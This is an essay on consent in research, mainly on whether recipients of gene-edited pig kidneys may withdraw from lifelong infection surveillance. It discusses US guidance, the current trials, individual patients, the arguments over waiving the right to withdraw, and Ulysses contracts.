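# Irrevocable consent and risk to third parties in xenotransplantation, germline editing and delegation to AI

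## What informed consent assumes, and where two medical cases break it

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after being told the relevant facts and understanding them. Doctors ask for it before they operate, and researchers before they enrol anyone in a study. Research participants also have the right to withdraw at any time, for any reason, without penalty.

Informed consent assumes that the person can change their mind and that the risk they accept is mainly their own. Both assumptions hold well enough for a trial of a blood-pressure pill, but poorly for transplanting pig organs into people and for germline editing, which alters the DNA of an embryo and possibly of its descendants. They are similarly weak when a person or an institution gives an AI system a power that nobody can easily take back and whose use affects others.

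### The elements of consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Consent is informed when the investigator discloses the information and the participant understands it, so the usual elements are disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and capacity.

Nobody can disclose everything, and the law has used different tests for what a patient must be told: what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own, perhaps unusual, values. US research rules use the reasonable-person test.

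Understanding is harder to secure. A consent form that lists every serious risk can be so long that few people absorb it, and many participants who have read a clear form still do not understand, for example, that they might receive a placebo. Therapeutic misconception is a participant's mistaken belief that a study exists to treat them, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Participants who believe this tend to overrate the benefits of joining and underrate the risks, and a dying patient with one experimental option left seems especially prone to the misconception.

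Voluntariness means nobody has coerced or unduly pressured the person. Capacity means being able to understand the information and use it to reach a decision. When a patient lacks capacity, the law usually lets someone else decide for them.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, checks all this before a study starts. Its members read the consent form and the protocol, the written plan of the study, then approve the study, demand changes or reject it. They can also waive the consent requirement, but generally only for research that poses no more than minimal risk to its subjects and meets several other conditions, so a transplant trial would not qualify.

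### Where the right to withdraw comes from

The Nuremberg Code came out of the American trial of 23 defendants, nearly all doctors, charged with murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. In August 1947 the judges set out ten principles for permissible research. Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, traces much of the wording to two doctors who helped the prosecution, Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, but credits the judges with explicitly adding a right to withdraw. The ninth principle lets a subject end the experiment once he has reached a state in which continuing "seems to him to be impossible". This is narrower than the modern right, because a participant who merely had second thoughts might not have met that condition.

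No country has adopted the whole Code as law. Its ideas spread through other documents, including the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration in 1964 and has revised it several times since. The current version requires researchers to tell people that they may refuse to take part, or withdraw their consent later, without reprisal.

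In the United States, the right to withdraw has legal force. Section 46.116 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires investigators in research that federal agencies conduct or support to tell each participant that they may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. Where appropriate, investigators must also explain the consequences of withdrawing and promise to share significant new findings that might affect the participant's willingness to stay. Consent forms may not contain language that appears to waive the participant's legal rights. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a parallel rule, in the eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, for trials of the products it regulates, including pig organs.

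In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance on what "stopping" means in practice. The guidance is not itself binding and predates the current version of the rule, but the department still stands by its general approach. When a participant leaves a study entirely, the investigator must stop all research procedures on that person and stop gathering new identifiable information about them from any source, but may keep and analyse the data the team already holds. NIH, the government's medical research agency, gives study teams similar instructions and lets them keep checking public records, for instance to learn whether the person is still alive.

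A participant can leave one part of a trial and stay in another. The department's example is a lung-cancer trial with up to six monthly cycles of an experimental chemotherapy, followed by scans and examinations every six months for five years. A patient who cannot bear the side effects may quit after the second cycle, and the investigator may then ask whether she will still come for the scans and examinations. If she says no, the follow-up stops too. In this trial, the patient takes on the main risk one cycle at a time, and the follow-up mostly serves the study. By contrast, a patient who receives a pig organ takes on the main risk in a single day, and the follow-up is partly meant to protect other people.

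People are ordinarily held to their contracts, so a right to withdraw from research needs a justification. A furniture maker who promises a hotel 500 beds by June may have to pay a penalty if he fails to deliver, and few people would say this violates his freedom. *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (Schaefer and Wertheimer, 2010) gives several reasons for treating research differently, none of them strictly necessary. Investigators know far more than participants do, and the burdens of taking part are hard to foresee. Investigators can protect themselves against dropouts by recruiting extra people, whereas a participant cannot spread her risk across many trials. Society also protects the body more than property, and the public is more likely to trust researchers who cannot force anyone to stay in a study.

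The right to withdraw matters more when less is known at the start. In the chemotherapy trial, suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a chance *q* that the drug will harm the patient by *h* in each of the six months, and that she can tell after two. Her expected harm is 6*qh* if she has to stay and 2*qh* if she can leave. Being able to leave therefore reduces her expected harm by 4*qh*, which is zero if she knew from the start that the drug would not harm her. If she had known that it would, she presumably would not have signed. The right therefore protects a person who signs without knowing whether the drug will harm her and finds out later.

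The right to withdraw bears on how anyone can consent to a first trial in humans. Ethicists generally accept that consent can be informed even when nobody yet knows the side effects, as long as the ignorance comes from the early state of the science and not from concealment. That seems right, but it means the participant consents with little information. This is much easier to accept when researchers must report what they learn and the participant is free to act on it. A participant who cannot withdraw has agreed in advance to accept whatever they discover.

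### Pig organs and edited embryos

Xenotransplantation means transplanting living cells, tissues or organs from one species into another, here from pigs into humans. Surgeons attempt it because human organs are scarce. In early 2022, the bioethicist L. Syd M Johnson wrote in The Hastings Center's *Xenotransplantation* that more than 100,000 people were on US waiting lists and 17 of them died each day. Zhai (2022), in *Xenotransplantation*, reports that only 19,454 of the 81,410 people waiting in China in 2019 received a transplant.

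Earlier researchers tried organs from monkeys and chimpanzees, until the FDA effectively ruled out primate donors in 1999 because of the danger of infection. Pigs are more distantly related to humans, and the human immune system attacks their tissue strongly. Scientists therefore edit the pigs' genes, partly to make rejection less likely and partly to disable viruses that pig cells carry. Recipients must still take immunosuppressants for as long as they have the organ. Surgeons at the University of Maryland put the first gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, reports that the early heart recipients survived only several weeks and that people with pig kidneys survived for months.

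The drugs that protect a transplanted animal organ from rejection also weaken the recipient's defences against any infection the organ carries. Virologists call an infection transmitted this way a xenozoonosis. It might adapt to humans and spread to other people.

Germline editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that descendants can inherit. Typically, an embryologist fertilises an egg in a dish and injects an editing tool. The best known is CRISPR-Cas9, in which a short piece of RNA guides a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it disables or rewrites the gene. If this happens early enough, every cell of the future child carries the edit, including the cells that later become eggs or sperm. The tool can also cut in the wrong place or edit only some of the embryo's cells. Gene therapy on a patient's blood or liver carries some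 of the same hazards, but the patient's descendants do not inherit the edits.

The medical aim of germline editing is to spare a child a serious inherited disease. Most couples at risk can already do that by having a clinic test several embryos and transfer one that is free of the disease. Editing would mainly help the rare couples who cannot produce an unaffected embryo, for instance because both partners have the same recessive disorder. A more contested aim is to protect a child against a disease the child does not have. He Jiankui gave this aim in 2018 when he announced the birth of twins in China whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV.

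### Irreversible and irrevocable

Both procedures are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects. This does not imply that consent to them is irrevocable, which would mean that the person is not permitted to withdraw it.

A patient can withdraw consent to take part in research even after an irreversible operation. A surgeon cannot restore the original heart of a patient who has received a pig heart, but the patient may still leave the study, refuse the next research blood test and keep the new heart. A surgeon can remove a pig kidney, but this does not necessarily remove any infection it brought.

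By contrast, nothing biological would prevent a transplant recipient from breaking a promise of lifelong testing for pig viruses, since the recipient could just not turn up. The obstacle is the protocol, in which researchers ask the recipient never to stop. Johnson objects that this amounts to denying the right to withdraw.

The two ideas were already confused with each other at Nuremberg. Under cross-examination, Ivy granted that the right to withdraw may not always exist. One of his examples was a set of American malaria experiments in which researchers had already infected their prisoner subjects. A prisoner could not undo his infection, but that was no reason to stop him from demanding treatment and refusing to give more blood for the study. The fact that he was infected does not settle whether the experimenters could rightly have held him to his agreement, which is a question about permission.

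Surgeons perform irreversible procedures every day with ordinary consent. Because no later choice can undo these procedures, they require good evidence and honest disclosure beforehand. Irrevocable consent also requires a reason why others may hold a person to a decision that the person now rejects. Schaefer and Wertheimer ask whether researchers may ever penalize participants for leaving a trial. They note that the common law already forbids physically forcing people to finish one.

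In germline editing, the parents can withdraw entirely until the clinic transfers the edited embryo to the womb. After the birth, they can withdraw only from follow-up studies. The child, who lives with the edit, never consented and so has no consent to withdraw.

### Risks to people who signed nothing

Defenders of informed consent often quote John Stuart Mill's claim that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. This implies that a patient can accept danger to herself, but it is much less clear that she can accept it for her husband or a stranger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, even a patient's right to refuse treatment holds only "absent severe jeopardy for third parties". A third party here is anyone put at risk by a trial they did not enroll in or a technology they did not choose.

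The US consent rule seems to have been written with the participant's own risk in mind. The Code of Federal Regulations lists what every participant must be told, including foreseeable risks "to the subject" and benefits "to the subject or to others", but not risks to others. The nearest exception is that investigators should, where appropriate, warn participants who are or may become pregnant of unforeseeable risks to the embryo or foetus. An ethics committee can ask for more than the list contains, but the list does not prompt it to do so.

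The definition of a research subject leaves the same gap. The regulations quoted in HHS guidance define a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. The wife of a pig-heart recipient does not meet that definition merely because she might catch an infection from him. She would become a subject if the study team tested her blood. Until then, she has no consent form and no study to withdraw from, however much she is exposed.

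Much ordinary medicine affects people other than the patient. A patient who takes antibiotics, for example, adds a little to the resistance that everyone else will face, and doctors don't ask those people for consent. This is why informed consent assumes only that the risk is *mainly* the patient's own. The harm feared from xenotransplantation in the 1990s was much greater. Zhai describes the possibility that an animal infection would mutate in a recipient with a weakened immune system, pass to others and, at worst, cause a pandemic. If that happened, the recipient would bear only a small part of the harm.

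In germline editing, the imbalance exists even if nothing goes wrong outside the clinic. The mother accepts the familiar risks of egg retrieval and pregnancy, but the risks of the edit itself fall on the child and possibly on the child's own children.

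## What a pig-organ recipient agrees to for life

In the United States, the duties of a pig-organ recipient come mainly from two federal documents. The first is a guideline on infectious disease from the US Public Health Service (PHS), the group of federal health agencies that includes the FDA and NIH. PHS (2001) is for sponsors, the companies or institutions that start a clinical trial and take responsibility for it, and for the local committees that review their plans. The second is the FDA's *Source Animal, Product, Preclinical, and Clinical Issues Concerning the Use of Xenotransplantation* (2016), which amended a version from April 2003 and is also for sponsors. The recipient signs only a consent form, which the sponsor has written with both documents in mind.

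### Samples, records and restrictions

The FDA asks the study team to collect samples from the recipient before and at the time of the transplant, one month and six months afterward, then yearly for two years, and then every five years for life. The team keeps the samples and the recipient's health records for 50 years. If an unexplained illness appears decades later, investigators can test the stored samples to find out whether the recipient had an infection and when it began. The US Public Health Service chose 50 years because of how long some viruses can stay in the human body without causing symptoms, and because American workplace-safety rules had set a precedent for keeping records.

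On this schedule, someone who lived for 30 years after the operation would give samples eleven times, six of them by the second anniversary. That is a small burden for a person who already sees transplant doctors often, but some of the other duties are more intrusive.

Recipients should tell the investigators whenever they move or change their phone number. They should give public health agencies long-term access to their medical records, which are kept confidential only as far as the law allows. They should immediately report any serious or unexplained illness in themselves or their contacts, and they are responsible for explaining the infection risk to those contacts. They may not donate blood, plasma, tissue, breast milk, eggs, sperm or any other body part for use in humans. PHS described this restriction as an interim precaution in 2001, but the FDA's later guidance still rules out giving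 blood or sperm.

Recipients admitted to hospital may have to stay in isolation. PHS wants the consent discussion to cover, as far as possible, which symptoms would lead to isolation and how long it would last. Recipients may also need to take precautions around live pigs, because the transplanted organ could make them vulnerable to pig diseases and they could then carry those diseases to a farm. The few kidney patients who keep pigs for a living might have to find other work.

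The last request is for a complete autopsy. PHS wants recipients to know how important this is, and encourages investigators to discuss it with the family in advance so that everyone knows what the recipient intended. Recipients depend on their relatives to honor that intention, and the relatives may feel differently when the time comes.

### Why the duties outlast the organ

Participants who stop taking the drug in an ordinary trial can usually expect follow-up to end after some time. For a pig-organ recipient, surveillance may continue after the treatment ends. PHS asks investigators to explain the importance of lifelong surveillance "even if the experiment fails" and the recipient's body rejects the organ or surgeons remove it. The request for an autopsy also still applies after removal.

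This is because an infection may already have spread beyond the organ. PHS had the history of HIV in mind. People carried that virus and passed it on for years before they fell ill, so it was established in the population before doctors recognised it.

Removing the organ may also not remove all of the animal's tissue, because cells can leave the organ and spread. By 2001 researchers had found baboon cells containing baboon viruses dispersed through the bodies of people who had received baboon livers. Those were livers, and baboons are much more closely related to us than pigs are, so we can't infer from these cases how many cells a pig kidney leaves behind.

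So there is a good public health case for continuing to test someone who no longer has a pig organ. The recipient has less reason to continue because they no longer benefit from the transplant, although early detection of an infection could still help them. Recipients seem most likely to want to stop testing at this stage, which is also when it matters most whether they are allowed to.

### Whether the rules forbid withdrawal

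The two American documents do not forbid withdrawal, though critics often say that xenotransplantation protocols do. Johnson's objection in the previous section is a version of that claim.

Neither document contains an explicit waiver of the right to withdraw. The FDA asks sponsors to disclose that surveillance is lifelong, which is different from asking recipients to give up that right. Both documents are also non-binding. PHS wrote that its guideline "does not operate to bind PHS or the public", which includes recipients.

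A stronger reason comes from the consent section of the PHS guideline. Before listing what recipients should be told about surveillance, it directs sponsors to comply with the federal consent regulations, which protect the right to withdraw and bar waivers of legal rights. A sponsor who follows the whole guideline therefore has to tell recipients both that lifelong surveillance is important and that they may stop. A clause in which the recipient gave up the right to stop would violate those regulations.

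The guidance is non-binding, but companies have good reason to follow it because the FDA decides whether a trial can go ahead. In October 1997 the agency halted every clinical trial that used pig tissue, after laboratory work showed that a pig retrovirus could infect human cells. Sponsors had to develop tests for the virus, plans to follow up recipients and consent documents that explained the danger. A company that left lifelong surveillance out of its protocol today would seriously risk having the FDA refuse it. This pressure falls on the company, however. A recipient who misses the seventh-year sample has broken a promise, but neither document sets a penalty for that.

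The plainest ban on leaving the surveillance programme would be a clause in the consent form stating that the recipient may not leave. A penalty could have the same effect. If a hospital refused to prescribe immunosuppressants to anyone who declined a research blood test, for example, the recipient would be formally free to leave but would lose the kidney by doing so. A court order to attend for testing, based on the consent form, would also be a ban.

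United Therapeutics, the company behind two of the current kidney trials, accepts only people who consent to take part "and for lifetime follow up", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney*, a copy of one trial's registry entry. Someone who refuses will not get the kidney, but agreeing at the start does not by itself remove the right to leave. Participants in ordinary trials also agree to attend all the visits, and they may still leave halfway through. The company also excludes people whose history of not following medical advice suggests they would not keep up with the demands of the transplant. It cannot force recipients to come back, so it makes sense to choose people who probably will.

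Quarantine does not count as a ban on withdrawal either. A health department might be able to confine a recipient who developed a dangerous infection, but it has that power over anyone with such an infection. It would not need the recipient's earlier consent, and leaving the trial would not prevent the confinement.

Critics have a point about how the PHS wording sounds to a patient. It refers to the "need" for recipients to comply and their "responsibility" to report a new address. A recipient who may depend on the same hospital for immunosuppressants, and perhaps for a later human kidney, might well hear these words as an order. If the consent form stresses the lifelong commitment on every page but mentions the right to stop only once, in standard wording near the end, many people will believe they cannot leave. That is a failure of disclosure, and the remedy is a clearer form. Some ethicists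 would instead make the promise enforceable, which would require a real waiver of the right to stop.

If a recipient left the study, the investigators could keep the data they already had, as in any other trial. The restriction on donating blood would also remain, because it protects the people who receive the blood.

### What the current trials ask for

United Therapeutics began its EXPAND trial in October 2025. NYU Langone Health's *First Gene-Edited Pig Kidney Transplant Clinical Trial Begins* describes a kidney from a pig with ten gene edits. Six add human genes to make the organ more acceptable to the human body, and four switch off pig genes to reduce rejection and limit the organ's growth.

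The company plans to enrol 50 people aged 40 to 70 with end-stage kidney disease who have been on dialysis for at least six months. Those under 50 qualify only if their antibodies would react against nearly every human donor. Some participants will be medically ineligible for a human transplant. Others will be on the waiting list but more likely to die or go without a transplant within five years than to receive a human kidney. Because participants have few alternatives, they may not be able to weigh a lifelong commitment freely.

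Participants must live within three hours' travel of the transplant centre. Women must be past the menopause or permanently sterilised, and men who could father a child must use highly effective contraception. In its guideline, PHS asked only that recipients know of a possible risk to a partner or child, so the trial's rules on reproduction are much stricter.

A second United Therapeutics trial, EXTEND (*Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the GGTA1 KO Thymokidney*), tests a "thymokidney", a pig kidney with a single gene edit and some of the pig's own thymus tissue attached. The thymus trains immune cells, and the added tissue is meant to teach the recipient's immune system to tolerate the kidney. The company moved the trial's start date from March 2026 to June.

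Both trials have a main phase of 24 weeks, in which the company measures whether the patient and the kidney survive and how well the kidney works. The length of the long-term follow-up after that is less clear than "for life" suggests. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes entries from the US trial registry, carries the EXPAND entry as updated in March 2026 and the thymokidney entry as updated in December 2025.

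| | EXPAND | Thymokidney trial (EXTEND) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned participants | 50 | 50 |
| Main phase | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Long-term follow-up, in the summary | Lifetime of the participant | Lifetime of the participant, or 52 weeks after removal of the kidney |
| Tracking of survival | Until death, up to 50 years | Until death, up to 50 years |
| Tracking of pig-derived infections | While the kidney works, up to 50 years, or 1 year after its removal | While the kidney works, up to 50 years, or 1 year after its removal |
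| Listed end date | October 2075 | March 2076 |

The thymokidney trial explicitly limits follow-up to one year after surgeons remove the kidney. EXPAND's summary includes a promise of lifetime follow-up with no exception, but its list of outcomes has the same one-year limit. In both trials, the company might stop looking for pig-derived infections a year after the kidney is removed, though it would continue for up to 50 years to record whether the former recipient was alive.

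The 50-year ceiling matters little, since it would take someone who enrolled at 50 to the age of 100. The one-year limit is more serious because it applies to people whose pig organ was rejected or removed, and PHS specifically asked for surveillance of that group. If United Therapeutics does stop testing them after a year, its trials fall well short of the lifelong standard.

The testing may not stop, though. A registry entry lists the outcomes that a sponsor undertakes to measure, and the full protocol may include safety testing that the entry leaves out. The EXPAND summary can be read that way, since it lists infection screening among the things that will continue for life. The thymokidney summary is harder to read that way, because the limit is in the description of the follow-up period itself. Agreeing to testing until death is quite different from agreeing to a year of testing after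 removal, so a patient should ask which applies before signing, and the consent form ought to specify it.

While the kidney is working, both trials require more monitoring than the FDA schedule does. The company will assess participants at least every 24 weeks, or more than 100 times over 50 years. The FDA's schedule would yield 15 rounds of samples in the same period. Once the kidney stops working, participants in either trial may be monitored much less than the federal agencies wanted.

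Local oversight can end sooner still. Northwestern University in Chicago is one of the EXPAND sites, and its biosafety committee reviews how staff handle the genetically engineered organ. According to its *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025), the committee will continue its oversight for six months after the last transplant there, provided that the site meets the other conditions for closing the study. That may be reasonable for a committee concerned with handling organs and waste, but it leaves the long-term duties largely to the recipient and the sponsor, and a company may find it hard to keep in touch with a recipient for 50 years.

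The third trial, RESTORE, comes from eGenesis, which supplied the pig kidneys for transplants at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. eGenesis plans to enrol 33 people aged 50 to 70 who are on the waiting list for a human kidney. The company expected to start in the first quarter of 2027, and HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026) gives a January start at ten US medical centres. As in the other two trials, eGenesis will judge safety and efficacy at 24 weeks.

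Every RESTORE participant will be on the waiting list for a human kidney, so some may well have the pig kidney replaced with one. The rule about surveillance after removal will matter a great deal to them.

A much smaller trial by the company ChoironeX has four planned participants, aged 18 to 70, according to Tundra Space's *Study of ChoironeX GalKO Porcine Thymokidney Xenotransplantation in End-Stage Renal Disease*. Lifelong surveillance of an 18-year-old who lived to 80 would last 62 years, longer than the 50-year storage period for her first samples.

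### Looney, Andrews and Falco

Three patients have already lived through different versions of this, though none was in the trials above. Their doctors treated them under expanded access, an FDA programme that lets people with life-threatening conditions use experimental products outside a trial. The trials' terms therefore did not apply to them, but we can work out what those terms would have meant for them.

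Towana Looney, from Alabama, gave a kidney to her mother in 1999. A complication of pregnancy later damaged her remaining kidney, and she started dialysis in December 2016. According to NYU Langone Health's *Gene-Edited Pig Kidney Gives Living Donor New Lease on Life*, her blood contained so many harmful antibodies that a matching human kidney was almost impossible to find, and she was running out of blood vessels that could support dialysis. Surgeons at NYU Langone gave her a pig kidney in late November 2024, when she was 53. She left hospital after 11 days and stayed in an apartment nearby so doctors could check her every day.

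The kidney worked for about four months. *Transplanted pig kidney removed after functioning in living patient* (McPhillips, Christensen and Kounang, 2025) reports that doctors then lowered Looney's immunosuppressants to treat an unrelated infection, and her body began to reject the organ. She and her doctors could have tried stronger immunosuppression, but they decided it was safer to remove the kidney. Surgeons took it out on 4 April 2025, 130 days after the transplant. She went back on dialysis and returned home to Alabama.

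Looney was able to end the treatment because dialysis could replace the kidney. Someone with a pig heart would need another transplant or a mechanical pump. But ending the treatment would not have ended Looney's surveillance. On the FDA's schedule, her six-month sample was due in late May 2025, about seven weeks after surgeons removed the kidney. If she lived for 30 years after the transplant, she would give eight of her eleven sets of samples without a pig organ in her body. Under the one-year limit in the two United Therapeutics trials, however, testing for infections could have stopped in April 2026.

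Tim Andrews, from New Hampshire, received a pig kidney from eGenesis on 25 January 2025. He had diabetes and had suffered a heart attack six months after starting dialysis. *The first 'across the bridge'* (Kounang, 2026) reports that the pig kidney lasted 271 days, a record at the time, before rejection forced surgeons to remove it in October. Back on dialysis, Andrews told his family that he didn't expect to survive the year. On 12 January 2026 the hospital told him it had a closely matched human kidney, and he received it the next day, 82 days after losing the pig kidney.

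Before the operation, his doctors checked whether the pig kidney had made him develop antibodies that would attack a human one, and found none. This matters for consent because a pig kidney would be a much worse choice if it ruined a patient's chance of a human transplant. eGenesis reports that a second of its five patients has since switched from a pig kidney to a human one. That is encouraging, but two cases cannot show how often the switch will work, and the company has an interest in the answer.

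Andrews is a more awkward case for surveillance than Looney. His one-year sample on the FDA's schedule came due twelve days after he received the human kidney, when he no longer had the pig organ that had made the testing necessary. But he was still taking immunosuppressants, at about a third of the earlier amount, and PHS warned that people with weakened immune systems may be at greater risk from animal infections. That is a reason to keep testing him, even though he might fairly regard himself as an ordinary kidney transplant patient.

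Molly Falco spent 11 months on dialysis and faced a wait of perhaps five to seven years for a human organ, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 58, Receives Kidney Transplant From a Pig and Makes Medical History* (2026). She said she was "willing to try anything". Surgeons in Boston gave her an eGenesis pig kidney on 22 November 2025. A year later she became the first person known to have lived that long with a pig kidney, and she still has it.

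She calls her life "almost normal", according to HealthDay. She cooks for her family, drives and plans to spend Christmas in Colorado. She had complications before February but has not needed a hospital stay since. She tires easily, wears a mask in public to avoid infections and has a slight tremor from her medication. Leonardo Riella, the doctor who oversees her care, told Boston 25 News that the anniversary was "not the finish line" (*Mass General patient marks 1 year living with genetically edited pig kidney*, 2026). He hopes the kidney will work for at least another year.

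A person willing to try anything to get off dialysis is unlikely to think hard about a blood sample many years later. On the FDA's schedule, Falco's next samples after the second anniversary would be due in November 2032, when she will be about 64, and then in 2037, whether or not she still had the kidney.

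## Whether a participant can give up the right to withdraw

A xenotransplant recipient who agrees to lifelong testing before the operation may no longer want a blood test ten years later. Under current American rules, she can stop coming. Some ethicists think this is too dangerous and want recipients to waive the right to withdraw in advance, so that their agreement would still bind them if they changed their minds.

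### Arguments for and against a waiver

Spillman and Sade (2007), in *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation*, argue that trials should require participants to waive the right to withdraw. They claim that US federal regulations require recipients to accept surveillance for life. If so, recipients effectively lose the right to withdraw as soon as the transplant is over. Spillman and Sade conclude that investigators should make this loss explicit and ask for a waiver, so that participants know what they are giving up and investigators respect their right to decide for themselves.

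An open waiver of the right to withdraw is better than a hidden one. However, the surveillance requirement comes from non-binding guidance, so recipients still have the right, and full disclosure means telling them so. Anyone who wants a waiver has to show that recipients *ought* to lose the right. The reason would have to be the danger to other people, since being honest with recipients doesn't by itself justify taking the right away.

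Denner attributes an argument of this kind to Entwistle and co-authors and to Hawthorne. As he describes it, recipients should have no choice about follow-up because nobody can be sure which pig viruses they carry, how long the viruses might lie dormant or whether they can spread. He also quotes Martine Rothblatt, the founder of United Therapeutics, who wrote in 2022 of a "kind of non-withdrawable informed consents to comply with infection control procedures". The registry entry for her company's EXPAND trial mentions lifetime follow-up but no waiver of the right to withdraw.

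Agreeing to be monitored for life is a much weaker commitment than waiving the right to withdraw. *Paediatric xenotransplantation clinical trials and the right to withdraw* reports an ethical consensus that recipients must consent to lifelong monitoring. In *Xenotransplantation and Lifelong Monitoring*, a letter about a meeting with the FDA, Bobier, Rodger and Hurst (2023) pointed out that consent does not guarantee compliance. They wrote that the requirement would be workable only if backed by legal procedures or police powers.

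Omelianchuk, Rodger, Bobier and Hurst argue in *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial* (2024) that requiring participants to waive this right raises ethical and legal obstacles so serious that a trial may not be justifiable, but that letting them keep it may pose a significant risk to public health. Denner reports that the same four described hypothetical cases in 2025 in which a recipient leaves the monitoring programme and exposes other people to a pig virus before anyone recognises the infection. They also ask whether medicine is ready for a treatment that needs compulsory lifelong monitoring. Johnson goes further in *Existing Ethical Tensions in Xenotransplantation*, counting the conflict between surveillance and participants' rights among the reasons not to pursue xenotransplantation at all.

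The risk added by withdrawal depends on three quantities: the share of recipients who stop attending (*w*), the chance that such a recipient is carrying an unnoticed infection that could spread (*i*), and the chance that the missed tests would have caught it in time (*d*). The added chance of an avoidable outbreak is roughly *w* × *i* × *d* for each recipient. A waiver can reduce only *w*, and only if somebody enforces it.

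Virologists would have to estimate *i*, but *d* depends partly on how often the team takes samples. The FDA's schedule has a sample every five years after the second anniversary. If an infection became detectable at a random moment between two samples, the next test would be two and a half years away on average, which is plenty of time for the infection to spread. With a visit every 24 weeks, as in the United Therapeutics trials, the average delay would be 12 weeks. Stored samples would still help investigators trace an outbreak afterwards. But compelling people to attend does little to prevent an outbreak unless they have to attend often, and then they give up much more by signing.

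The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, has recommended keeping the right to withdraw. In *Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials*, Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon (2025) drew on interviews with 28 kidney-transplant candidates, 28 transplant experts and 23 ethics-committee chairs and other specialists in research ethics, and on a survey of 142 candidates. They recommend that investigators tell participants that enrolling means agreeing to monitoring for a stated period, and that monitoring protects their contacts and the public as well as themselves. Investigators should also explain that some infections might lead to a report to the health authorities and to quarantine. A participant who later refuses monitoring should still be free to withdraw. If she develops symptoms that might come from a pig infection, the authorities can take the same measures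 they would for anyone else.

Maschke and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient who leaves with an undetected infection could endanger the public. Waiting for symptoms is reasonable when people fall ill at about the time they become infectious. It would work badly for an infection that, like HIV, spreads long before symptoms appear. It also requires the doctor who eventually sees the patient to know that she once had a pig kidney. The recommendations partly address this by giving every participant a sheet listing the symptoms to watch for and whom to contact.

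Silverman and Odonkor (2022), two doctors at the University of Maryland, also want both monitoring and freedom to leave. In *Reevaluating the Ethical Issues in Porcine‐to‐Human Heart Xenotransplantation*, they write under the heading of respect for persons that doctors must monitor recipients for infection and respect their right to withdraw at any time. If a recipient refuses a test, the doctor can fulfil only one of these duties.

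### Lifelong care and lifelong surveillance

Denner thinks the dilemma does not exist. Every transplant recipient needs immunosuppressants and medical supervision for life, whether the organ came from a person or a pig. Recipients who stopped treatment would lose the organ and die, so they cannot realistically leave medical care. While they are in care, any symptom will bring them to a specialised centre that can test for human and pig infections and trace their contacts. People who receive human organs already agree to lifelong aftercare, and nobody asks them to waive the right to withdraw. Denner writes that a patient who did give up the drugs would be risking her own life but would no longer pose a risk to society.

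This fits heart recipients fairly well. A person with a pig heart who stops taking immunosuppressants will probably die soon, so few people would stop taking them to avoid a blood test.

It fits kidney recipients much less well, because they can survive losing the organ. Maschke and colleagues want every kidney trial to have an exit strategy for this, which might include dialysis, a human kidney or another pig kidney. Towana Looney and Tim Andrews both survived the removal of their pig kidneys, and there were still reasons to test them afterward.

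As Denner could point out, a former recipient is unlikely to leave medical care altogether. A dialysis patient typically sees nurses three times a week and would usually die within weeks if she stopped treatment. A person with a human kidney still needs immunosuppressants and a transplant centre. But this care would not include surveillance unless somebody added it. Dialysis staff check a patient's potassium and blood count, but they don't test for pig retroviruses, store her blood cells for 50 years or ask whether her husband has had an unexplained fever.

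Even a patient with a working pig kidney can take her pills and let the clinic measure her kidney function, but refuse the extra tube of blood for virus testing. Under the American guidance this would be an ordinary partial withdrawal. Denner's argument shows that she cannot safely withdraw from everything, but the people who want a waiver are worried about patients refusing the virus testing.

If a hospital made virus testing part of routine care, fewer patients might well refuse it, since people rarely ask what each sample is for. But a competent patient would still have the right to refuse, because she may decline clinical tests as well as research ones. If the hospital hid the test's purpose, it would not have her informed consent.

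Recipients may also comply less reliably than Denner expects. Silverman and Odonkor cite studies that found noncompliance rates of 20 to 50 per cent after heart transplants. These figures include missed pills and appointments, so they do not mean that up to half of the patients left care. But if people miss doses that keep them alive, some will surely miss a test that mostly benefits others.

The University of Maryland's first pig-heart patient had been ineligible for a human heart because of a history of noncompliance. Trials can try to exclude such people, as United Therapeutics does, but Silverman and Odonkor think there is only weak evidence that hospitals can predict compliance. Hospitals commonly assess a patient's social support, but several meta-analyses found no relationship between it and compliance after the transplant. Silverman and Odonkor would therefore use the assessment to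 find patients who need more help and give it to them.

The same patient's infection suggests that good care does not guarantee good surveillance. He caught porcine cytomegalovirus from the transplanted pig heart. Denner, a virologist, says the team had screened the pig with an inappropriate test, although correct methods had existed since 2016. He adds that this virus does not infect human cells, so it was no danger to the public. But a specialist team looking for pig viruses missed it, and ordinary clinics would not be looking for them at all.

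Denner himself seems to accept that medical care does not fully resolve the conflict between withdrawal and public health obligations. He wants the US health department to revise its guidance on withdrawal to deal explicitly with xenotransplantation, which he says would help to reconcile the two.

### Ulysses contracts

In a Ulysses contract, a person binds their future self and authorises others to ignore a later refusal. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship to its destruction. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them not to untie him until they have passed the Sirens, however much he begs.

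The idea entered medicine through psychiatry. A woman with bipolar disorder might know that during a manic episode she always insists she is well and refuses treatment. While she is well, she signs a directive for her doctors to admit and treat her in the next episode even if she objects. Her doctors have a reason to follow it, because she wrote it when her judgement was sound and the illness will be affecting her judgement when she objects. The directive no longer applies once she recovers.

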